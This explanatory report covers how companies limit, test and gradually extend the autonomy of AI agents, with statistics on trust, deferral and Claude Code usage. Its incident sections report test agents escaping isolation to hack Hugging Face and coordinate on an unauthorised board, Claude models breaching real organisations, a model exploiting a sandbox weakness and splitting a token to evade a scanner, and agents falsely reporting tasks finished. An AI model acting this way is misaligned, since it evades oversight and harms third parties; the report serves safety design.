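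Envelopes reduce *L* without changing *p*. Anthropic divides the risk of running an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do, which it calls the blast radius. Better models and safeguards have reduced the chance, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. Anthropic judged the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too large for release in April 2026. Training and automated reviewers affect only what a model tends to do, whereas an enforced limit holds regardless of what causes the failure.

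In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude a malicious request disguised as routine work, and Claude sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Checks that compare an agent's actions with its user's request could not have caught this, because the user had made the malicious request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have prevented the leak.

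Tight limits on what an agent can do also save people's time, since actions that cannot do much harm don't need approval. In Claude Code, a sandbox that lets the agent edit files in its own workspace, with no network access by default, cut permission prompts by 84%. According to Anthropic's announcement of the feature, users can choose which folders and network addresses the agent may reach. For customers who can't be expected to judge technical commands, Anthropic prefers a boundary with no exceptions, so Cowork, its product for office work, runs the agent's code in a separate virtual machine.

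These limits require money and effort. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. A sealed environment can also make the agent harder to monitor. Security teams at some of Anthropic's customers found that their monitoring software could not detect activity inside the virtual machine.

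A limit can also permit more than its author intended. Anthropic once assumed that the network addresses on its approved list were safe, but later found that approving an address meant approving everything a program could do there. The failure was in a part Anthropic had written itself, while the established isolation software it uses has been dependable. For the shop, approving a supplier's website might also approve its message board, file uploads and credit application form.

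### When the limits failed in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking ability with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and entered other companies' systems to look for answers to the test.

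The research institute METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A risk estimate that treated each agent's run as independent would have been badly wrong, because the agents shared discoveries and took up one another's goals. Some reasoned that the attack was probably outside their task and continued anyway.

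The incident happened partly because the agents had no acceptable way to stop. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and those that put in the most effort tried increasingly risky routes. Limiting effort and accepting "I could not solve this" as a valid result would probably have ended many of these runs earlier, though nobody has tested this on the same agents.

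OpenAI was also slow to detect the problem. One of its teams saw signs of the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand the significance of those signs. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents were online again. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. OpenAI had not known that they were attacking Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also stresses. OpenAI, which calls the incident a "warning shot", has since tightened isolation and internet access and is putting more computing power into monitoring the agents' written reasoning.

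OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had a fictional scenario and a target to break into, but a misconfigured test left real systems accessible. OPB's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the earliest incidents dated from April and that two of the organisations had not noticed anything.

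Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that Anthropic found the three incidents among 141,006 test runs. That is about one in every 47,000 runs, so someone reading a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly have missed all three. The three models also behaved differently once they had evidence that their targets were real, so a model's own judgement is a weak substitute for a working boundary.

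OpenAI's agents bypassed existing limits, while Anthropic's models went through a gap nobody knew about. Both companies were testing hacking skills, so the incidents aren't evidence of how often an agent that orders stock would leave its envelope, but they do suggest that a company should test the envelope separately from the agent. Before each run, a short script inside the stock agent's environment could try to reach a forbidden website and place a $1,001 order, and the run would start only if both attempts failed. An alarm outside the agent's control should go off if either action succeeds later.

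## How can an agent earn more autonomy?

As the online shop learns how well its refund agent works, it may want to relax the agent's limits. The usual approach, graduated trust, gives an agent little independence at first and more as its record improves. GitLab, which sells software-development tools, describes three stages. The agent first suggests actions for a person to carry out, then acts with a person's approval, and finally runs alone within set limits while people handle exceptions. GitLab advises setting an explicit threshold before each step up, such as a success rate over a stated number of cases.

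### A schedule for the refund agent

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for companies that run many agents, assigns trust to each skill instead of to the whole agent. On a single call, a sales agent might assess a customer's needs without supervision but only draft contract terms. The table applies the design's four levels to the shop's 380 daily refunds of up to $100, using illustrative thresholds.

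| Level | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move up | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Drafts a refund but never pays it | 300 correct drafts in a row | 1 day |
| Assist | Pays after the clerk approves | 3,000 correct proposals in a row | 8 days |
| Sampled | Pays alone, and the clerk checks 19 refunds a day | 3,000 correct refunds in a row among those checked | 158 days |
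| Full | Pays alone, and the shop audits its records later | None | None |

The shop also needs a rule for reducing the agent's autonomy, such as moving it down one level whenever it makes two wrong refunds in a week. Evidence comes much more slowly at the sampled level because only the refunds the clerk checks count.

Higher levels of autonomy may also need different kinds of evidence. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording what coding agents do, requires a record of every hand-off before agents may build on one another's work. An agent that publishes software unattended also needs a log that people can replay and a mechanism that revokes its permission if its results get worse.

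### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* clean runs, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, for example, we can say only that the agent fails less than about 1% of the time.

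To show that failures are rarer than one in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. How long that takes depends on the work.

| Request | Cases a day | Time to support "under 1%" | Time to support "under 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $100 | 380 | 1 day | 79 days |
| Refund from $100 to $200 | 19 | 16 days | Over 4 years |
| Complaint about an injury | 1 | 300 days | 82 years |

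The shop most needs evidence about injury complaints, but it would collect it most slowly. One failure would also raise the number of runs required for small refunds from 30,000 to about 47,000. Even an agent that fails on average once in 100,000 runs has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000, so a strict test will often reject a good agent.

A run counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If the clerk catches 13.6% of mistakes, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, 300 approvals without a detected mistake support only the conclusion that the agent's error rate is under about 7%.

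Counting streaks is also risky. An agent that misreads one complaint in 50 has about a 0.2% chance of getting 300 in a row right. But if the shop restarts the count after each mistake, the agent will eventually reach 300 by chance, after about eight weeks on average at 380 refunds a day. The shop should count every case, including the failures, and restart the count only after changing something that could have caused the failures.

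### The miles needed to prove a car safe

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The table gives the test miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a driverless fleet matches or beats those rates.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
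|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The car's rate, to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is lower, if it is really 20% below the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The last row also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove the cars safe before release. They recommended simulation and other tests, pilot schemes, and regulations that change as evidence accumulates.

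Waymo reported in September 2026 that its driverless cars had covered over 270 million miles by the end of June. This is close to the first figure in the table, 275 million miles, but Waymo accumulated its miles largely by running a taxi service, so they could not have justified starting the service. The figure in the table also assumes no fatal crashes, and Waymo's main published results combine deaths with serious injuries.

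The combined figures are still strong evidence. Over 220.6 million miles to March 2026, Waymo reported 47 (94%) fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than it would expect of human drivers, which implies about three crashes instead of 50. It takes far fewer miles to detect a reduction that large than one of 20%. Waymo made these calculations itself and acknowledges that no comparison is perfect, partly because people don't report all their crashes.

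The shop can use the same approach and count more frequent events that may precede a disaster. For example, the $200 cap will probably block payments more often than large losses occur. But having few blocked payments doesn't prove that large losses are rare, because the two may have different causes.

### Why a good record may not transfer

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future runs will resemble past ones. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) shows how much results can depend on the setting. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin, it was 4% above the human rate, though the sample was small. A refund agent could likewise handle refunds for lamps well but do badly when the shop starts selling furniture that arrives in several parcels.

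An agent that does well may be given harder work, so its past record can understate its future failure rate. Suppose a shop's agent fails on 0.1% of simple complaints and 5% of complicated ones, and at first handles only simple ones. Pleased with the results, the manager adds complicated complaints until they make up a fifth of the total. The failure rate rises to about 1.1%, 11 times the earlier rate, although the agent hasn't changed.

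A model update changes the agent instead of the work. If the supplier replaces the model every 60 days, the agent handles about 23,000 small refunds between updates, so the shop can never collect 30,000 clean runs on one version. The shop could run old emails through the new model before switching, which would take hours instead of months, but that wouldn't show how the model handles complaints unlike any the shop has received.

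A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model will act differently, but the models in Anthropic's hacking incidents did so once they had evidence that their targets were real. The shop should therefore rely more on checks of the agent's ordinary work than on separate tests, and make any cases it plants look like real emails.

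### Learner drivers and junior doctors

Graduated driving licences use the same idea for people. A learner first drives with an adult, then alone but with limits, such as no late-night driving or carrying several teenagers, and finally without special restrictions. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) compared US states over time and linked stricter schemes to fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but more among 18-year-olds. One possible explanation is that some teenagers waited until they were 18, when the stages often no longer applied, and then started driving with little practice. Staged autonomy for agents carries a similar risk if users can skip stages, as many Claude Code users did when they turned off permission prompts.

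Medical training is a closer match to per-skill trust. Supervisors decide separately for each activity, such as admitting a patient or inserting a line into a vein, whether a trainee may only observe, act with a supervisor in the room, act with one on call, or act alone. At the most senior level, the trainee may supervise others. There is less evidence that this system improves patients' outcomes than there is for the benefits of graduated licences.

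Learner drivers and trainee doctors improve during the supervised period. An agent usually doesn't unless someone retrains its model or updates its instructions, so its early stages serve mainly as a test. After six months at the assist level, an agent that hasn't been changed is no more skilled than it was on the first day, but the shop knows more about how well it works.

### Promotion, demotion and expiry

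Most proposals make it harder for an agent to gain autonomy than to lose it. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), moving up requires both evidence that the agent is competent at the skill and a recorded decision by a person, while the system moves the agent down automatically when quality falls. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, demotes an agent only for the category of fault in which its failure rate has become too high. Frequent human overrides also trigger a review. *The Agentic Company OS* doesn't let AI agents edit the file that records their trust levels.

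This asymmetry makes sense when a wrong promotion does more harm than a wrong demotion. If the shop demotes a good refund agent, the clerk has more to read for a few days. If it promotes a bad one, customers receive the wrong refunds until somebody notices. But rapid demotion can make an agent's level swing up and down, so *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests a cooling-off period before the level can change again.

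*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which grades robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, doesn't accept expired evidence as grounds for promotion. It also allows a downgrade when evidence expires, when monitoring stops working, or when the system or its surroundings change. The shop could apply this by giving the agent a 90-day permission to pay small refunds. If nobody renewed it, the agent would go back to asking for approval.

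GitLab recommends almost the reverse once a step has met its threshold. Reviewers should then regularly ask why autonomy hasn't widened, so anyone who wants to keep the limits has to justify them. That could be reasonable for small refunds, where the shop can collect 30,000 cases in under three months. It would be a poor default for injury complaints, because the shop will never have enough cases to tell whether the agent should have more autonomy.

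Some proposals combine several measures into one score. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) rates an agent's trust *T*, stability *S* and risk *R* from 0 to 1, then calculates a readiness score of 0.5*T* + 0.3*S* − 0.2*R*, which determines one of six levels of authority. With these weights, an agent with perfect trust and stability scores 0.6 even at the highest risk, while an agent rated 0.6 for both trust and stability scores only 0.48 at zero risk. The first agent would therefore count as readier for authority, even though its mistakes could be far worse. The paper acknowledges that its weights and thresholds are design choices that have not been empirically calibrated.

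*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* favors separate limits for different kinds of action over a single trust score. A trading agent might qualify to trade small amounts of widely traded shares but still be barred from borrowing, trading derivatives or moving funds, because its success with shares would be weak evidence of how well it would do those things.

### Certificates from a third party

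The shop can judge its own agent, but a business that deals with the agent may want an independent opinion. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A government agency, non-profit organisation or company could issue them. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests before granting the certificate.

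Other agents could read the certificate too. If the shop's agent received a request from a supplier's agent, it could check whether that agent normally consults a person before committing to a large order. A new tool or a different environment would invalidate the certificate, although Feng and colleagues would allow a faster renewal after minor changes.

Such a certificate would limit how independently an agent works without showing that it works well. An agent certified at Level 4, where the user approves consequential actions, could still propose terrible actions to a user who approves everything. The issuer would also face the 3/*n* problem. If an agent asked for approval in all 300 tests that required it, the issuer could claim only that it skips approval less than 1% of the time.

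### OpenAI's withdrawal of access

OpenAI had to withdraw autonomy from a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff used the model internally, with limited access and monitoring, and observed failures that earlier tests had not revealed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled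 it while the program ran. OpenAI noted that each step in such a sequence could look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, since its models had been forgetting them. A new monitor follows the whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

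Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to stop, which timed out before it ran. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

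The replay is weaker evidence than it may seem, because OpenAI used the same failures to design the safeguards. OpenAI also didn't report how many sessions took place in those several weeks, so outsiders can't calculate what failure rate the clean record supports. It published the account on 20 July 2026, the same day it linked the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. Weeks of good behaviour under close monitoring would have been a poor predictor of how agents behaved in that hacking test.

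## Can an agent judge for itself when to ask?

A track record can show the online shop which kinds of request its refund agent handles well, but not which future refunds it will get wrong. If the agent could pick out the doubtful cases and pass only those to the clerk, the shop would get most of the benefit of a human check with far less work for the clerk. Researchers call this deferral, and Mirsky requires it of any agent at Level 3.

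### When asking is cheaper than guessing

Deferral applies the shop's rule for when a review pays for itself to one case at a time, using the agent's own estimate of its chance of being wrong. If that chance is *q*, a mistake costs *L*, asking costs *c*, and the clerk always answers correctly, the agent should ask when *q* × *L* > *c*. For example, if a wrong refund costs $120 and a question costs $6, counting the clerk's time and the customer's wait, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%.

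This works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, so that about 97% of the refunds it rates at 97% are right. Suppose it rates 100 refunds at 97%, but only 80 are right. It pays them all without asking, and the shop loses $2,400 instead of the $360 expected from its ratings. Asking about all 100 would have cost $600.

The shop could correct for this by treating "97%" as 80%. But the agent would then ask about all of those refunds, which is no better than a rule that the clerk approves everything. To ask selectively, the agent also has to give higher ratings to the refunds it gets right. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

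### Stated confidence and actual success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties on 100 software tasks. After a coding agent finished, a second agent using the same model inspected the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
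| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Newer models have since replaced all three. The low AUROC scores are a bigger problem than the overconfidence, because no threshold can separate good work from bad if both get similar ratings. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs helped somewhat, reducing the share of failed tasks it rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45% across the three models. But with GPT-5.2-Codex, the reviewer lowered all its ratings by about the same amount, which a statistical correction could do better.

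Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models make poor decisions when they misjudge their chances of success. They offered models nine programming contracts, one after another, that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could complete about half. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After some failures, the Claude Sonnet models declined more and earned more, although they had barely improved at telling which contracts they could complete. It therefore seems easier to give an agent a sensible rule for asking than to make its estimates accurate.

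### Learning to defer

A model can learn during training when to hand a case to a person. In a method called learning to defer, developers train the model together with a second component that decides who handles each case. They need past cases that record both the right answer and what the person decided. Training penalizes the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the person's mistakes on the cases passed to them, with an added penalty for each time the person is asked. It adjusts both components to reduce the total penalty.

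The advantage is that the rule accounts for the clerk's abilities as well as the agent's. Suppose the agent gets 10% of refunds wrong, both for complaints in German and for warranty disputes. The clerk reads little German and gets 30% of the German complaints wrong, but only 1% of the disputes. With the costs above, keeping either kind of case costs $12 on average, while passing one on costs $42 for a German complaint and $7.20 for a warranty dispute. The agent should therefore keep the German complaints and hand over the disputes, even though it is equally likely to be wrong about both.

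The rule goes out of date when the clerk changes jobs or gets tired. It also suits single decisions better than long tasks, where the agent often has to decide when to stop as well as whom to ask.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can be added to an existing model without retraining it. The shop collects old emails for which it knows the right action, and records the probability the agent gave that action for each email. Suppose the probabilities for nine emails are 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10.

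The shop then chooses an error rate it can tolerate, *ε*. With *n* old cases, the threshold is the probability at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, in the list. For an error rate of 20%, that is the eighth probability, 0.35. When a new email arrives, the agent puts every action with a probability of at least 0.35 into a set of plausible actions. If the set holds exactly one action, the agent takes it, and otherwise it asks.

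| New email | $40 refund | Replacement | $160 refund | Plausible set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "One lamp of four is broken, please refund it" | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | $40 refund | Pays $40 |
| "One arrived smashed, can you sort it out?" | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 | $40 refund, replacement | Asks |
| "Lamp broken. My order came to $160" | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.88 | $160 refund | Pays $160, wrongly |

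If new emails resemble the old ones, the right action will be in the set at least 80% of the time on average. This holds even if the agent's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a worse agent will ask more questions. If the tolerated error rate were 10%, the threshold would fall to 0.10, and the second email's set would contain all three actions.

The 2023 paper *Robots That Ask For Help* applied the idea to a robot that used a language model to plan its actions. The system, KnowNo, asked a person for help when its set contained more than one plausible next action. If a robot like this were told to fetch "the bowl" from a counter with two bowls, it would ask which one.

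The guarantee is an average over all emails, so if one in 1,000 involves an injury, the agent could mishandle all of those emails and still meet a 99% target. Like a clean record, the guarantee also doesn't cover emails that differ from the old ones, such as a fraudster's.

### Do agents notice what nobody has told them?

The refund agent can choose between three listed actions, but agents with open-ended tasks often have to notice that a request leaves something out. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), tests agents on 300 programming and database tasks with three to five gaps each, such as a missing number or two contradictory instructions. To pass a task, an agent had to fill every gap, and it could fill a gap only by asking a simulated colleague about it. The table shows the share of tasks solved within three attempts.

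| Model | Database tasks, told everything | Database tasks, has to ask | Coding tasks, told everything | Coding tasks, has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |

The later GPT-5.5 had the best combined result of the ten models on the leaderboard, but it solved only 29% of the tasks when it had to ask. The scoring is harsh because there are almost four gaps per task, and an agent with an independent 50% chance of noticing each one would find them all in only about 7% of tasks.

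Agents also asked many needless questions. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per coding task, and only 26% addressed a real gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 per database task, and 36% addressed a real gap. The simulated colleague recognised only the gaps on its list, so some of the rejected questions may have been reasonable.

How much an answer helps an agent also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a detail from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at a fixed point while the agent was working. On short tasks that involved using tools, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through solved 78%, compared with 80% for agents told at the outset. Agents that learned it 30% of the way through solved 50%, and those that learned it at 70% solved 39%, about the same as agents that never learned it. Late answers helped more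 on coding tasks, where agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through solved 71%, compared with 46% for those that never did.

When Gulati and colleagues let agents decide when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it asks early enough.

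Asking every question at the start would not solve the problem either. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the written request alone. An agent should probably confirm the goal before it starts and keep looking for gaps as it works.

### What training can change

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final bonus based on the share of gaps it found. Without the bonus, asking a question raised the model's expected score only if the question had more than a one in four chance of being relevant. A company with busier staff could set a larger penalty.

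After training, the model found more gaps, asked more relevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that some of the skill is general. But each test used only 30 tasks.

Other researchers train the confidence rating itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model state its confidence at each step of a task and scored each statement against the final result. The score is 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model's average score is highest when it states its true chance of success. If that chance is 70%, it scores 0.79 on average by stating 70%, and 0.70 by stating 100%.

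In a simulated household game, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it solved as many tasks as before. From its first step, it could identify tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. An agent trained this way might learn that warranty disputes are difficult without knowing which ones it was getting wrong. The shop could get much the same result by sending all warranty disputes to the clerk.

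### Confidence over a long task

An agent's confidence is least useful in the middle of a long task, when a warning could save the most work. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on difficult research questions that required searching the web. Halfway through, the models' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of their answers turned out to be correct. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones (0.5 is chance), was no higher than 0.60 at that point and reached 0.85 only when the agents had finished. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to agents changing direction, since doubts about an abandoned search are a poor guide to whether the final answer is right. Confidence was more informative midway through coding tasks, where it is harder to abandon earlier steps.

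An agent may become more or less overconfident as it works, without its confidence becoming much more useful for deciding when to ask. Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed through coding tasks. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence usually fell, but by about as much for successes as for failures.

At the end of the research tasks, a confidence rating below 90% identified 76% of the failures, and 88% of the answers flagged this way were wrong. Waiting until the end is reasonable for research because a wasted search does little harm. Checking at the end would be too late for a refund agent that had already paid. The shop can avoid this by making payment the last step and having the agent rate its confidence just before it.

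### Mistakes the agent cannot see

An agent can't ask about a doubt it doesn't have. In one of the database tasks, GPT-5.4 was asked to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. The question it was then answering was clear, so it had no reason to ask. In *Agents of Chaos*, several agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. Likewise, the refund agent that overlooks a customer's cut hand will be confident that the case is only about a broken lamp.

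### Tired users and reluctant agents

An agent that asks too often can wear out the person it asks, as repeated permission prompts seem to. In a study of 700 incomplete software requests, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that extra questions could waste the user's effort without improving the result. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes asking only when the answer is expected to both clarify the user's goal and improve what the agent does next. Under this rule, an agent handling the refund for a broken lamp would not ask what colour the lamp was, because the answer makes no difference to the refund.

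Some agents don't ask even when they have good reason to. In eight of 20 database failures where Claude Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong, although it could have asked for help. Training may be part of the cause. Trinh and colleagues point out that most tests give a lucky guess the same score as an answer the agent has checked, so a model trained to do well on them has little reason to ask.

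The problem is worse if a model is pursuing something its user would forbid, because asking would get it stopped. Better calibration would not have stopped those OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face despite recognising that the attack was probably outside their task.

### What self-limitation adds to external limits

An agent that asks when it is unsure can catch cases that no rule anticipates. The shop's $200 cap would not stop the agent from sending a $40 refund to a customer who wanted a replacement, but asking the clerk would. The cap protects the shop when the agent is confident but wrong, or has a reason not to ask.

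The shop can combine the two by letting the agent ask for extra checks when it is unsure, but not skip required ones when it is confident. The agent can ask the clerk about a $40 refund if it has doubts, but a $150 refund always needs her approval. The shop also has to check some of the refunds the agent was sure about, or it won't find out how often the agent is wrong when it doesn't ask.

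## How much autonomy do agents have in practice, and how fast is it growing?

An agent's autonomy depends on its model's skill, the permissions its user grants, and how often it pauses to ask questions. People who say that agents are becoming more autonomous may therefore mean that models can complete longer tasks alone, that users let agents act without approval, or that agents run longer before stopping.

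These measures can differ widely for one agent. Suppose the online shop's refund agent uses a model capable of a task that takes a skilled person five hours, and its settings let it work all night without approval. If it handles each email in 45 seconds and then waits for the next one, it never runs for longer than 45 seconds.

### How long Claude Code runs

The most detailed public evidence on how long agents run comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which timed turns in interactive Claude Code sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

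The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Only one turn in 1,000 exceeds that percentile, so a developer who sends 20 prompts a day would have a turn that long about once every 50 working days.

The figure rose smoothly, without jumping when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic suggests it rose because experienced users were trusting the agent with more ambitious work and the product was improving. It fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled in about a month or because people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

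Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy because faster models finish the same work sooner and harder tasks take longer. Anthropic still concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It also reports that its own staff's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

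The staff figures support this conclusion better than the turn lengths do. A 45-second turn may only mean that the user asked for something that took 45 seconds. Users may also have good reasons to keep the agent on short tasks, since a model that can sometimes complete a five-hour task may fail too often to be left unsupervised on one.

### Approving less and interrupting more

The February study also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions increased too, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

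Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That would mean users move from being in the loop to being on the loop. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The approval figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so those who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication were unusually heavy users, averaging about five sessions a day. Part of the difference in approval may therefore come from enthusiasts behaving differently from casual users, rather than from experience changing how everyone behaves.

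Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so users had to change a setting to stop the prompts. Auto mode is now the default, so a session without manual approval is a weaker sign of trust.

### A million actions by other companies' agents

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by agents its customers had built on its models. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, based on the call's context.

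Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Involving a person in some way is also a much looser condition than requiring their approval.

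The 0.8% figure is a share of actions, not of tasks. If every task took 125 tool calls and only the last, an email to a customer, was irreversible, 0.8% of calls would be irreversible even though every task included one. Software engineering, where agents make long series of edits that users can undo, accounted for nearly half of the sample.

People were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude detected some human involvement in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic offers two explanations: approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

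Autonomy and risk don't always rise together. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while automatic cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2 and 7.7. Trading's low risk score looks odd, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real and suspects that many of the riskiest-looking actions were tests. Agents that triage customer-service requests averaged above 6 for autonomy, so the shop's refund agent would probably be among the more independent ones.

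These findings describe one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying records, so they relied on Claude's ratings and checked them against internal data where they could. They also could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic later studied another aspect of autonomy, how users and agents divide decisions. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude.

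On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100. It took about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

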